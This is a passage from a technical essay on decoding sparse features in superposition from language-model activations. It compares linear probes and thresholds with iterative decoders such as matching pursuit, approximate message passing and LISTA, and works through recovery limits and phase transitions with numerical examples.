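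The ReLU discards a little information about whether feature 1 is on. A reading of −1 always means that feature 1 is off, while a reading of 0 can mean that both features are on, and the ReLU returns 0 for both readings. For p = 0.01, the AUC is about 0.995 with or without the ReLU, but very slightly lower with it.

The running example, with 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, behaves similarly. With 40 active features, the best linear readout has an R² of 0.125. Matched filters followed by a ReLU with a bias of −0.5 raise this to about 0.6, if we treat the interference as Gaussian. The ReLU helps mostly by removing small errors on thousands of inactive features. But it doesn't change which features have readings above 0.5, so we could have identified those from the matched-filter readings alone.

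Shi and colleagues follow Prieto and colleagues in saying that a feature is in non-linear superposition if some decoder reaches a chosen R² but no linear decoder does. Both features in the one-dimensional code meet this definition when p is small, even though a linear classifier detects them almost perfectly. The 4,073 words that only a nonlinear decoder could recover from the Wikipedia autoencoder may likewise include many that a linear classifier would detect.

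### Detection on every input

Garg and colleagues extend their lower bound for recovering accurate values to the easier task of detecting whether a binary feature is on. Each feature i only needs a probe vector bᵢ and a cut-off tᵢ such that ⟨bᵢ, y⟩ is above tᵢ when the feature is on and not otherwise. This has to hold for every input with at most k active features. The same lower bound, which grows almost as fast as k², still applies.

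The proof begins by scaling each probe so that it returns 1 when its own feature is the only one active. The cut-off must then be below 1, and it can't be negative because the reading is 0 when no feature is active. If d is too small, the earlier argument from Alon's rank theorem and Turán's theorem gives a feature i whose probe has responses of the same sign to at least k other features, each above 1/k in absolute value. If these responses are positive, switching on k of those features produces a reading above 1 while feature i is off, which is a false detection.

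If the responses are negative, the constant in the argument must be 2/k instead of 1/k, which doesn't change the order of the bound. Switching on k − 1 of these features together with feature i then brings the reading down to zero or below, so the probe misses feature i.

Garg and colleagues state the theorem for k below √m, but their proof relies on a rank theorem that requires m to be larger than about 4k³. For k = 40 that means more than 250,000 features, so the proof does not cover the running example.

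The result extends to neurons. Suppose a neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a bias and applies an activation function that never decreases, such as a ReLU. Suppose also that its output is positive exactly when feature i is on. Because the activation function never decreases, every input with the feature must have a larger weighted sum than every input without it. A threshold on the weighted sum therefore separates the two groups, so the neuron's weights already form a working linear classifier. The bias and the activation function can't reduce the order of the width needed.

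The same limit applies to estimating values to within any error below ½, because thresholding such an estimate at ½ detects the feature. Vompa applies the result to ordinary sparse autoencoders, whose encoders compute one weighted sum per feature and then apply a ReLU, and classes them with linear decoders despite this nonlinearity. The result covers only decoders that use a single weighted sum for each feature. Garg and colleagues leave open what a two-layer network could do, since it could use estimates of other features to help correct a reading.

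### Finding all the active features in one pass

A single threshold can separate the active features from the inactive ones only if every active feature has a higher reading than every inactive one. A guarantee of this can cover either every possible set of active features or nearly all sets.

The guarantee for every set uses the coherence μ of the dictionary, which is the largest absolute inner product between two feature directions. Suppose that k features are active, with strengths between z_min and z_max, and that there is no noise. An inactive feature has a reading of at most kμz_max, which it reaches if every active feature interferes as much as possible. An active feature has a reading of at least z_min − (k − 1)μz_max. A cut-off fits between these two values if

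k < ½(1 + (1/μ)(z_min/z_max)).

When all strengths are equal, the condition becomes k < ½(1 + 1/μ). Papyan and colleagues cite the same limit for more elaborate decoders that solve an optimisation problem, where it holds for any strengths. A single threshold therefore has the same worst-case guarantee as those decoders when strengths are equal, and a weaker one when they are unequal.

In the running example, the largest overlap among the 8.4 million pairs of random directions is about 0.23, so the condition covers at most two active features. Even a perfectly arranged dictionary of this size would have a coherence of at least 0.041, so the condition would cover at most twelve. In general, the coherence μ can't be much smaller than 1/√d when there are many more features than dimensions, so the condition never covers more than about √d active features. Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour (2010),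 in *Why Gabor Frames?*, call this limit the "square root bottleneck".

Bajwa and colleagues get past the bottleneck by allowing a small share of failures. They fix the dictionary and choose the set of active features at random, with every set of size k equally likely. This order suits a trained network. They place no restriction on the values of the active features, but the dictionary has to meet two conditions:

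- The coherence μ is at most 0.1/√(2 ln m), so that no two directions are too similar.
- The average coherence is at most μ/√d. To calculate it, add up one feature's inner products with all the others, keeping their signs, and divide by m − 1. The average coherence is the largest absolute result for any feature. A low value means that a feature's overlaps mostly cancel.

Both conditions are easy to check for a known dictionary, unlike restricted isometry constants. The guarantee also depends on the minimum-to-average ratio (MAR), which is the squared strength of the weakest active feature divided by the average squared strength of the active features. If μ is of order 1/√d and noise is not the main problem, a single threshold finds the exact set of active features with a failure probability of at most 6/m, provided d is of order (k log m)/MAR. The required d grows in proportion to k rather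 than k².

The constants are again too demanding for the running example. The first condition would require a coherence of at most 0.025, which is below the minimum of 0.041. But we can work out directly what a threshold would do there. Each of the 4,056 inactive features has a reading with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.28. The 40 active features have readings with mean 1 and nearly the same spread. Treating both as Gaussian gives these averages:

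| Cut-off | Active features found, out of 40 | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39 | 150 |
| 0.75 | 33 | 15 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.7 |
| 1.15 | 12 | 0.08 |

A cut-off of 0.5, halfway between off and on, misclassifies fewer than 4% of the inactive features. But there are so many inactive features that the resulting list has about 150 wrong entries and 39 right ones. Raising the cut-off enough to remove the wrong entries also removes most of the active features. If k is known, the decoder can instead take the 40 highest readings, and it would get about 31 right and 9 wrong.

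### How strong features hide weak ones

The MAR appears in these guarantees because a threshold treats interference from strong features the same way as signal from weak ones. Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal calculated this effect in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (2008) for random dictionaries and a decoder that selects the k readings with the largest absolute values. The main steps without noise are as follows.

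1. Every active feature adds interference to the other readings in proportion to its own squared strength. If the average squared strength is s², the interference on any reading has a variance of about ks²/d.
2. The highest of the m − k inactive readings is then about √(2 ln(m − k)) standard deviations above zero.
3. The weakest active feature has an expected reading of z_min, but interference may lower it. When at most half of the features are active, allowing for another √(2 ln(m − k)) standard deviations is enough.
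4. The weakest active reading therefore stays above the highest inactive one if z_min is larger than 2√(2 ln(m − k)) · √(ks²/d).

Squaring both sides and using MAR = z_min²/s² gives the number of dimensions:

d > (8/MAR) · k ln(m − k).

The formula describes the limit of many features, but it also roughly matched results with only 100. Fletcher and colleagues ran 1,000 trials at each of many settings, and the formula came close to the point where the success rate dropped below 99.5%. For the running example, where all strengths are equal and the MAR is 1, the formula gives about 2,660 dimensions. The example has only 512, which is why no cut-off in the table works.

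If one of the 40 active features is active at a tenth of full strength, about 1,450 inactive features have readings above its expected reading of 0.1. The MAR is then about 0.01, so the formula requires about 260,000 dimensions, or more than sixty per feature.

A single strong feature has a similar effect on all the others. If one of the 40 features has a strength of 10 and the rest stay at 1, the strong feature contributes 100 to the sum of squared strengths and the other 39 together contribute 39. The strong feature is easy to find, but the interference on an inactive feature rises from 0.28 to 0.52, and false detections at a cut-off of 0.5 rise from 150 to almost 700.

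Reducing the noise would hardly help. Noise multiplies the required number of dimensions by (1 + SNR)/SNR, where SNR is the ratio of stored signal power to noise power. This factor is 2 when signal and noise have equal power and 1.1 when the signal has ten times the power of the noise. It never falls below 1, because interference between the features causes errors even without noise. Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2009) call this interference "self-noise" in *On-Off Random Access Channels*.

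Their 2009 paper is about how a radio receiver can identify which of many devices are transmitting. Each device has its own code, which corresponds to a feature direction. A nearby device can drown out a distant one, which engineers call the near-far effect. Mobile networks reduce it by adjusting how strongly each device transmits, so that all signals arrive with about the same power.

The normalisation layers in a language model don't equalise the strengths of its features. They rescale the whole activation vector, which, as Vompa notes, changes the signal and the interference by the same factor. Feature strengths seem to be far from equal. When Vompa trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen3-4B, the estimated strengths fell off steeply and included some extreme outliers.

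A threshold can still be useful here if only the strong features are needed. Bajwa and colleagues prove that, for dictionaries that meet their two conditions, a high enough cut-off almost always returns a list without false detections. The list includes every feature whose squared strength is sufficiently far above a level set by the interference and the noise. Weaker features are missing from the list, so a feature's absence is poor evidence that it is inactive.

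The threshold misses the weak features, but other decoders may still recover them. Fletcher and colleagues compare the threshold with two decoders that take the other active features into account: the lasso, which fits all the feature values jointly with a penalty on their total size, and orthogonal matching pursuit, which finds one feature at a time and removes its contribution before looking for the next. When noise is low, the number of dimensions these decoders need does not depend on the MAR.

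## Iterative decoding and message passing

A threshold removes small readings but leaves interference in the readings it keeps. Once a decoder has a rough estimate of the active features, it can reduce this interference by subtracting their contribution from the activation vector and reading the remainder again. Weak features that strong ones had hidden become easier to detect, which improves the estimate and so the next subtraction.

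### Subtracting and reading again

In the triangle of feature directions at 120 degrees, with feature 1 at full strength, feature 2 at half strength and feature 3 off, the matched filters return ¾, 0 and −¾. Feature 2 is active but its reading is zero, so it cannot be detected with any threshold. An iterative decoder could instead take the highest reading, add it to that feature's estimate, subtract the reading times the feature's direction from the activations, and repeat.

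| Step | Readings of the remainder | Change | Estimates afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | feature 1 up by 0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0.375, −0.375 | feature 2 up by 0.375 | 0.75, 0.375, 0 |
| 3 | 0.188, 0, −0.188 | feature 1 up by 0.188 | 0.938, 0.375, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0.094, −0.094 | feature 2 up by 0.094 | 0.938, 0.469, 0 |

Feature 2 appears as soon as the decoder has subtracted most of feature 1. Every two steps cut the remaining error to a quarter, and the estimates approach the true values of 1, ½ and 0.

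The same thing happens with thousands of features. Let ẑ be the current estimate of the feature values z. Reading the remainder y − Aẑ with matched filters and adding the result to ẑ gives

ẑ + Aᵀ(y − Aẑ) = z + (AᵀA − I)(z − ẑ) + Aᵀ·noise.

The matrix AᵀA − I contains the overlaps between feature directions. In a plain linear readout, these overlaps multiply the feature values. In iterative decoding, they multiply only the error z − ẑ, so interference shrinks as the estimate improves. *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Maleki and Montanari, 2009) describes this as interference suppression. Most features are off, so a well-chosen threshold removes most of the error at once by setting their readings to zero.

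### Three ways to use the remainder

L1 minimisation doesn't mention a remainder at all. Among all vectors x that would produce the observed activations, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum:

minimise |x₁| + … + |xₘ| subject to Ax = y.

Linear programming solves this problem exactly. For noisy activations, the lasso drops the constraint and minimises ½‖y − Ax‖² + λ(|x₁| + … + |xₘ|), where λ sets the strength of the penalty on nonzero values. The earlier repair for the triangle, subtracting the smallest reading from all three and rescaling, amounts to L1 minimisation. The vectors that fit the activations there all differ by a constant added to every entry, and the smallest nonnegative one contains a zero.

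L1 minimisation is also guaranteed to recover every vector with at most k active features if the restricted isometry constant δ₂ₖ is below √2 − 1 (about 0.41), a condition Vompa cites. Random dictionaries meet this condition once d is of order k log(m/k).

Matching pursuit is the greedy procedure from the table. Orthogonal matching pursuit adds a refit after each selection:

1. Read the remainder r with all the matched filters and select the feature with the largest absolute reading.
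2. Fit the values of all the features selected so far to y by least squares.
3. Set r to y minus the fitted sum, and repeat.

In the triangle example, matching pursuit finishes after two selections because the refit gives the exact values. In the running example, with 4,096 features in 512 dimensions and 40 active, the highest active reading is typically about 1.6, well above the highest inactive one. Matching pursuit requires only the highest active reading to exceed the inactive ones, whereas a single threshold requires even the lowest active reading to exceed them. Each correct selection also removes one source of interference. However, matching pursuit never removes a selection, so an early mistake stays in the fit.

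Iterative thresholding updates all the features together:

ẑ(t+1) = η(ẑ(t) + Aᵀr(t)), with r(t) = y − Aẑ(t),

where η is a thresholding function and t counts the rounds. Iterative hard thresholding keeps the k largest entries. Iterative soft thresholding uses the soft rule, and it converges to the lasso solution if each round applies only a small enough part of the correction Aᵀr(t). For a random dictionary with eight features per dimension, standard theory guarantees this when the part is below about a seventh. Taking full steps, with a threshold that follows the shrinking error, would be much faster, but then the method breaks down at values of k that L1 minimisation handles easily. Donoho and colleagues found the cause and a cheap remedy.

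### Approximate message passing

Approximate message passing (AMP) starts from ẑ(0) = 0 and r(0) = y and repeats two lines:

ẑ(t+1) = η(ẑ(t) + Aᵀr(t); θ(t))

r(t) = y − Aẑ(t) + (n(t)/d) · r(t−1)

Here η is soft thresholding with threshold θ(t), and n(t) is the number of nonzero entries in ẑ(t). The only difference from iterative thresholding is the last term, called the Onsager term in statistical physics, which adds back a share of the previous remainder. The general form of the algorithm uses the average slope of η instead of a count. Soft thresholding has slope 1 for readings whose magnitude exceeds the threshold and 0 for the rest, so computing the average slope only requires counting the nonzero entries.

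The Onsager term cancels a feedback loop. If one coordinate of the remainder is slightly too high, multiplying by Aᵀ spreads the excess over all the features, in proportion to each direction's entry at that coordinate. Multiplying the surviving estimates by A then brings part of the excess back to the same coordinate. Each surviving feature's contribution is proportional to the square of its entry there, so the contributions all have the same sign and add up. The squared entries average 1/d, so n surviving features return about n/d of the original value. Subtracting Aẑ(t) from y removes this amount along with the real features, and the Onsager term adds it back.

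With 40 active features and a threshold of 1.63 standard deviations, 39 active features pass the first round, along with about 420 inactive ones, most with small values. The correction is 457/512, or 89%, of the previous remainder.

*The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs* (Bayati and Montanari, 2010) compares AMP with a hypothetical procedure that draws a new random dictionary in every round. The estimate would then be independent of the overlaps that multiply it in the next round, so by the central limit theorem the interference would be Gaussian and need no correction. A real decoder uses the same dictionary throughout, so its estimate depends on the overlaps, and the errors are correlated with them instead of averaging out. A threshold chosen for Gaussian noise of a known size is then wrong, and the mistake carries over into later rounds. The Onsager term cancels this dependence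 in the limit of large dictionaries.

The name comes from belief propagation, an older algorithm that uses a network with a node for every feature and a node for every dimension. It sends a separate message along each connection and avoids the feedback by leaving out of each message whatever its recipient contributed. The running example would need about 2.1 million messages in each direction per round. Donoho and colleagues showed that one number per feature and one per dimension are enough, provided that the Onsager term corrects for the difference.

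### State evolution

Because the error stays Gaussian, a single number describes it. Let τ(t) be the standard deviation of the error in the readings ẑ(t) + Aᵀr(t), just before the threshold. Let σ be the standard deviation that noise alone would give a matched-filter reading. Then

τ²(t+1) = σ² + (m/d) · E[(η(Z + τ(t)G) − Z)²],

where Z is the value of a randomly chosen feature and G is a standard normal variable. This recursion is called state evolution. The expectation is the average squared error after thresholding, and multiplying it by m/d gives the total squared error over all features, divided by d. That is the interference variance in the next round.

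For the starting value, the estimate is zero, so the error is the whole signal. If k features are active at strength 1, then

τ²(0) = σ² + k/d.

This is the variance of the linear readout, whose interference of √(k/d) gave an ordinary matched filter an error of 0.28 at k = 40. The readings are also the same, since ẑ(0) + Aᵀr(0) equals Aᵀy. A matched-filter probe is therefore the first step of AMP before the threshold is applied.

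Iterating without a nonlinearity helps very little. Bayati and Montanari analyze AMP with a simple rescaling in place of the threshold and find that it ends up as accurate as the best linear estimator. In the running example, this lowers the interference variance from 0.078 to 0.068 and improves the signal-to-interference ratio by 7%, the same improvement as training a probe.

With a soft threshold at 1.63τ(t), the recursion gives the following values of τ(t) for the running example without noise:

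| Rounds completed | k = 40 | k = 80 | k = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear readout) | 0.280 | 0.395 | 0.484 |
| 1 | 0.205 | 0.338 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.151 | 0.299 | 0.421 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.268 | 0.407 |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.220 | 0.390 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.137 | 0.376 |
| 20 | 0.0006 | 0.053 | 0.372 |

At k = 40, the first round reduces the sum of squared errors to about 21, compared with 40 for an estimate of zero, and each later round cuts the variance nearly in half. The AUC for a feature active at a tenth of full strength starts at 0.60, the same as for the linear probe, and rises to 0.88 after five rounds and practically 1 after ten. At k = 80, the decoder needs about 35 rounds to get as far as it did in ten at k = 40. At k = 120, it stalls at 0.37 and never recovers the features.

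Bayati and Montanari prove that state evolution is exact for dictionaries with independent Gaussian entries, in the limit where m and d grow at a fixed ratio and the number of rounds stays fixed. Their proof requires the thresholding function to be continuous with a bounded slope, so it covers soft thresholding but not hard thresholding, which is discontinuous. They also show that the root mean square of the entries of r(t) approaches τ(t), so AMP can set its thresholds without knowing the true features.

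### How many features the decoder can recover

Between k = 80 and k = 120 there is a sharp boundary, and state evolution locates it with a little arithmetic. Suppose that the error is already small, so that every active feature is far above the threshold. Soft thresholding at 1.63τ then leaves an average squared error of (1 + 1.63²)τ² = 3.66τ² on each active feature, mostly from shrinkage. Each inactive feature contributes 0.0325τ² on average, because most inactive readings become zero. The error keeps shrinking only if the total is below dτ², which requires

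3.66k + 0.0325(4,096 − k) < 512.

This holds for k up to about 104, or k/d = 0.20. A higher threshold would shrink the active features more, and a lower one would let through more inactive ones. A multiple of 1.63 allows the largest k for this ratio of features to dimensions.

Mathematicians had already found the same boundary for L1 minimisation by counting the faces of high-dimensional polytopes. Donoho and Tanner (2009) set out the theorem in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*. For a dictionary with independent Gaussian entries, there is a critical value of k/d that depends only on d/m. As the dictionary grows, the fraction of inputs that L1 minimisation recovers exactly tends to one below this value and to zero above it. Donoho and colleagues found that the polytope and state evolution formulas agree to within numerical precision.

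Both k = 40 and k = 80 are below the recovery boundary. Without noise, the activation vector determines every feature value exactly, even for weak features that a linear probe barely detects, and an efficient algorithm can recover these values. If the decoder uses a one-sided threshold for nonnegative features, the boundary rises to about 135 active features.

The boundary does not depend on the sizes of the active features. For L1 minimisation without noise, success depends only on which features are active and on their signs. In AMP, once a feature is well above the threshold, soft thresholding makes an error of about θ on it, however strong it is. A feature at strength 10 then contributes no more error than the others. Iteration can therefore identify every active feature in 512 dimensions even when the weakest is at a tenth of full strength, whereas a single threshold would need about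 260,000 dimensions.

The theorem also corrects the often-repeated figure of 920 dimensions for a million features with 100 active at once. The formula for the boundary has no unknown constants and gives about 1,300 dimensions for typical inputs and a random dictionary without noise. A guarantee for every input would require more dimensions.

Donoho and Tanner tested how much the boundary depends on the matrix having Gaussian entries. They solved nearly three million random problems with eight other kinds of matrix, including matrices of zeros and ones and random rows of a Fourier transform. The number of active features at which half the attempts succeeded closely followed the Gaussian curve in every case. Careful statistical analysis found differences at small problem sizes, but these shrank as the number of unknowns grew from 200 to 1,600. The width of the transition also shrank, in proportion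 to 1/√m.

### Noise and weak features

With noise, τ²(t) can't fall below σ², and in practice it levels off above it. In the running example at k = 40, each round leaves about 54% of the interference variance, so τ² settles at about 2.2σ², the solution of τ² = σ² + 0.54τ². The factor rises to 5.8 at k = 80 and 31 at k = 100. *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Maleki and Montanari, 2010) shows that the worst-case ratio of squared error to noise variance for the lasso is finite up to the noiseless boundary and infinite beyond it. A small amount of noise therefore doesn't move the boundary, but it reduces accuracy more as k approaches it.

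This loss hardly matters for strong features. If σ = 0.05, AMP reaches an effective noise of 0.074 at k = 40, and features at full strength are more than 13 standard deviations above zero. AMP can list all of them without a mistake, which no single cut-off on the linear readings can do. The loss matters more for features at a tenth of full strength. The table shows the AUC for one such feature alongside 40 others at full strength. The last column gives an upper bound for any real decoder, calculated for an ideal decoder that receives the exact values of all the other features and subtracts them.

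| Noise in a reading (σ) | Noise share of the activations' squared length | Linear readout | AMP | All other features known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 3% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 34% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Iteration helps a lot with weak features when there is no noise, but it barely helps in the last row. That row is not an extreme case, since the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Some of that remainder is probably structure that a better dictionary would capture. But if most of it behaved like random noise, no method, including a nonlinear decoder, could add much for features this weak.

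### When the dictionary is unknown or not random

All of these decoders use A in every round, but a researcher studying a trained network has only an estimate of it. Errors in the estimate act as additional noise. If each learned direction has a cosine of 0.95 with the true one and the errors are unrelated, 40 active features at full strength add noise of about 0.09 to every reading. The AUC for the weak feature then falls from 1 to about 0.7, even if the activations have no noise.

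The calculations for AMP also need a dictionary that looks random. AMP's correction, the Onsager term, assumes that the squared entries of the feature directions are all about 1/d and that the overlaps have no pattern. *Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing* (Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the entries average zero, and shows that when they don't, subtracting averages from both sides of the equation restores a zero average. A similar projection could remove a component that all the feature directions share. There is no such simple fix for clusters of related features, like the month words in the Wikipedia autoencoders. With these clusters, the Onsager term no longer cancels the feedback correctly, and AMP can diverge.

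L1 minimisation always returns an answer, but the answer may be wrong. Donoho and Tanner give the trivial case of a matrix of all ones, where every feature has the same direction, so the features cannot be separated. A subtler failure occurs when one feature's direction is a combination of others. Suppose that "red" has direction (1, 0), "car" has direction (0, 1) and "sports car" has the direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71). An ordinary red car produces the vector (1, 1). Representing it with "red" and "car" gives an L1 norm of 1 + 1 = 2, while using "sports car" alone at strength 1.41 gives an L1 norm of 1.41. L1 minimisation therefore returns "sports car", and so does any method that looks for the fewest active features. Such coincidences are extremely rare in a random dictionary, but a network that places related features near one another may produce them routinely. A decoder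 that selects only for sparsity also ignores correlations between features, which could be used to identify more likely combinations.

### Using what is known about feature values

Soft thresholding assumes only that most features are off. If the distribution of feature values is known, Bayati and Montanari note that the best function to apply to each reading is the conditional average

η(x) = E[Z | Z + τG = x].

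For features that are either 0 or 1, and on with probability p, this average is a logistic sigmoid of (x − ½)/τ² + ln(p/(1 − p)). The curve gets steeper as the noise falls, so early rounds give intermediate values and later rounds give values close to 0 or 1. Unlike soft thresholding, the sigmoid doesn't shrink the estimates of features that are almost certainly on.

Krzakala and colleagues calculated how much this can help. In their main example, 40% of the features are active, with Gaussian values, and there is no noise. The table shows how many dimensions per feature each method needs.

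| Method | Dimensions per feature (d/m) |
|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 0.40 |
| AMP with the correct distribution | 0.59 |
| L1 minimisation | 0.75 |

Exhaustive search tries every possible set of active features and solves for their values. Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues (2011) explained in *Statistical-physics-based reconstruction in compressed sensing* that only the correct set gives a consistent solution once there is at least one more dimension than active features. But there are too many sets to try, about 10³⁴⁵ for 200 active features out of 4,096.

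Between 0.40 and 0.59, the activations determine the features, but AMP doesn't recover them. State evolution has two stable fixed points in this range, one with zero error and one with large error. A decoder that begins with no information starts from high error, so it reaches the high-error point first and stays there. Krzakala and colleagues compare this to a liquid cooled below its freezing point, which stays liquid until a seed forms even though the crystal is more stable.

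The comparison led them to dictionaries that contain a seed, a small block of features measured with extra dimensions so that AMP could recover those first. Each block overlapped its neighbours so that the solution could spread. With 40,000 features, 40% of them active, and 0.5 dimensions per feature, AMP solved problems with these dictionaries that it can't solve with an ordinary random one. The obstacle therefore depends on how the dictionary is arranged as well as on its size. For random dictionaries, known methods of this type have been proved to stop at the gap, but nobody has proved that efficient recovery is impossible there.

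AMP benefits less when it assumes the wrong distribution of feature values. When Krzakala and colleagues decoded values of ±1 while assuming they were Gaussian, AMP barely outperformed L1 minimisation, and over a narrow range it did worse. Learning the distribution's parameters from the activations during decoding recovered part of the lost performance. The gain from a correct distribution also depends on how compressed the features are. Donoho and colleagues prove that as d/m approaches zero, no function that has to work for every distribution of feature values can raise the boundary appreciably above that of soft thresholding.

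Noise makes the gap less important. For Gaussian feature values at 40% density, the gap disappears once the noise reaches about 0.2% of the signal's power. The best achievable error then changes smoothly with the number of dimensions, and AMP achieves it. Language model activations have far more than 0.2% of their variance unexplained, so there may be few features that the activations determine but AMP can't recover. Features with only a few possible values could behave differently.

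Even exhaustive search needs a minimum number of dimensions to recover the features. *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011) describes this threshold for independent features. Below it, the probability of error tends to one for every decoder, however much computation it uses. The threshold depends on the distribution of the features' values. For continuous values it is one dimension per active feature, while features restricted to a few known values can be recovered from fewer.

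### Four regimes

These limits divide the problem into four regimes. The table shows these regimes for the running example, assuming typical inputs without noise and features with continuous values of similar size.

| Regime | What can read the features | Active features in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly readable | Matched filters and one cut-off | Up to about 7 |
| Readable by an efficient nonlinear decoder | L1 minimisation or AMP | Up to about 104 |
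| Determined by the activations, but with no known efficient decoder | Exhaustive search | Up to 511 |
| Not determined | Nothing | 512 or more |

The limit of 7 applies to recovering the complete list of active features without errors. A probe for one named feature at full strength remains useful far beyond that limit, so the end of the linear regime depends on the task. The limit of 104 rises to 135 if the decoder uses the fact that the values are nonnegative, and it may rise further if the decoder knows their full distribution.

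Noise blurs these boundaries and makes them depend on each feature's strength. At k = 40 and σ = 0.1, a probe can detect any one of the full-strength features, and AMP can list nearly all of them correctly. A feature at a tenth of that strength in the same activation vector is largely undetermined, because no decoder can detect it with an AUC above 0.76.

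## What a network's later layers can read

A single neuron in the next layer is a linear probe with a threshold, so the limits that Garg and colleagues proved for such probes apply to it. They don't apply to a whole network, because later neurons can combine the outputs of many earlier ones. AMP gets its accuracy from this kind of combination. Whether a network could do the same depends on how many neurons and layers it would need, and on whether training would produce suitable weights.

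### Iterative thresholding as a stack of layers

Iterative soft thresholding already has the form of a neural network. Suppose that each round applies a share 1/L of the correction Aᵀ(y − Aẑ(t)), where L is usually the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. With λ as the lasso penalty, the update becomes

ẑ(t+1) = η(Wẑ(t) + Vy; λ/L), with W = I − AᵀA/L and V = Aᵀ/L.

Each round takes a weighted sum of the previous estimates and the original activations y, then applies a threshold. For nonnegative features, the threshold is a ReLU with a negative bias. Ten rounds therefore form a ten-layer network with m neurons in every layer and direct connections from y to each layer.

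In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed learning the matrices from examples instead of calculating them from A. Their network is called LISTA, for "learned ISTA" (ISTA is short for iterative soft thresholding). Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* that ISTA is only guaranteed to converge at a sublinear rate, while later variants of LISTA provably converge at a linear rate, meaning each layer cuts the error by a constant factor. If each layer halves the error, it shrinks a thousandfold in ten layers, whereas an error that falls in proportion to 1/t takes 1,000 rounds to shrink that much.

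LISTA shows that a feedforward network can read compressed features much better than a linear probe can. But LISTA needs one neuron per feature in every layer, and a language model's layers have only a few times d neurons. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. One round of thresholding over the dictionary of 65,536 directions would take more than four layers' worth of neurons. The whole model could run about seven rounds, with no neurons left for anything else.

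A transformer passes a vector of d numbers from layer to layer, but ẑ, the vector of estimates, has m entries. The network would also have to compress its estimates again after every round, which would bring back interference.

A network could estimate only some of the features. In the running example with 40 active features, a hidden layer of 4d neurons is wide enough to estimate half the features in the dictionary. One round of AMP over all the features lowers the standard deviation of the interference from 0.280 to 0.205, which raises the AUC for a feature at a tenth of full strength from 0.60 to 0.63. If the round covers only half the features, the standard deviation is about 0.245 and the AUC is 0.61.

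A linear probe can cancel interference from at most 511 features by being perpendicular to their directions, whereas the hidden layer could estimate and subtract 2,048. A realistic layer may therefore read better than a linear probe when a few thousand common features cause most of the interference, but its advantage would probably be much smaller when the interference comes evenly from a very large dictionary.

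### Sparse recovery in the prompt

Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run a version of LISTA on a problem in its prompt. The prompt lists N examples, each consisting of a row of a known matrix and a measurement, which is the inner product of that row with a hidden sparse vector z, plus noise. All the examples share the same z, and the transformer has to predict the measurement for a new row. The N examples correspond to the d dimensions.

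Attention is well suited to computing the correction Aᵀ(y − Aẑ), which is a sum over the examples, because attention adds up contributions from earlier positions in the prompt. The ReLU layers can apply the threshold. Liu and colleagues show that with suitable weights, the transformer's estimate of z converges at a linear rate in the number of layers.

An ordinary LISTA network learns to decode one fixed matrix, but the transformer takes the matrix from the prompt, so it can handle matrices that were not in its training data, as well as different numbers of examples. In experiments, trained transformers did substantially better than classical iterative algorithms. They performed about as well as LISTA-type networks that had the advantage of being trained and tested on the same matrix. When the nonzero entries of z followed a pattern, the transformers learned to use it.

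This doesn't show that language models decode their own activations the same way. The matrix here is written out in the prompt, while a model's feature dictionary is only implicit in its weights. The example problem also isn't in superposition inside the transformer. Each row of the matrix has one entry per unknown, so a transformer that holds a full row at each position needs at least as many dimensions as there are unknowns. It can then give every entry of ẑ its own coordinate, which a compressed activation vector can't do because it has fewer dimensions than features. Finally, the theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. Good performance after training makes it plausible that a transformer learned a similar algorithm, but other algorithms could perform equally well.

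### Reading features in groups

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study how a network can compute the logical AND of every pair of features, such as "the text is French and contains a question". Each feature is 0 or 1, and at most k are active at once. Each neuron gets a random group of features, so the network doesn't need one neuron per feature.

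One neuron can compute one AND, because ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. But 4,096 features form 8.4 million pairs. The construction of Hänni and colleagues makes the pairs share neurons:

1. Connect each neuron to each feature with a small probability p. All connections have weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1.
2. A neuron's output is then the number of active features in its group minus one, or zero if no feature in the group is active. Only neurons with at least two active features in their group respond.
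3. To read the AND of features i and j, average the outputs of all neurons connected to both.

Suppose that there are 2,000 neurons and p is 0.1, so a typical pair shares about 20 neurons. If three features are active, the expected averages are:

| State of features i and j | Average output of their shared neurons |
|---|---|
| Both on, with one other feature active | 1.1 |
| One on, with two others active | 0.2 |
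| Both off, with three others active | 0.03 |

A linear readout of the neurons can therefore recover the AND, even though no neuron is dedicated to it. The readings fluctuate around these averages, but in the proof, p is chosen so that every pair shares enough neurons to keep the fluctuations small. For a fixed k, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m.

That figure assumes that every feature arrives on its own input line. If the features are in superposition, the neurons must first read them with matched filters. This doesn't require an extra layer, because the matrix of matched filters and the matrix of random connections multiply into a single d-by-d weight matrix. But each neuron then receives only the sum of the readings in its group, including all their interference, which raises the required width to about m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

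AMP can't be fit into a narrow layer in the same way. It applies a threshold to each of the m readings before recombining them, and the matrices before and after this nonlinearity can't be merged into one. A narrow layer has enough units to apply a threshold to each group of features, but not to each feature.

Hänni and colleagues require linear accessibility on every input, not just a high AUC. A linear classifier can label every input correctly and still not meet this standard if inputs with and without the feature lie very close together on either side of its boundary. A layer with moderate weights can't turn such a small difference into a clean 0 or 1 for later layers to use.

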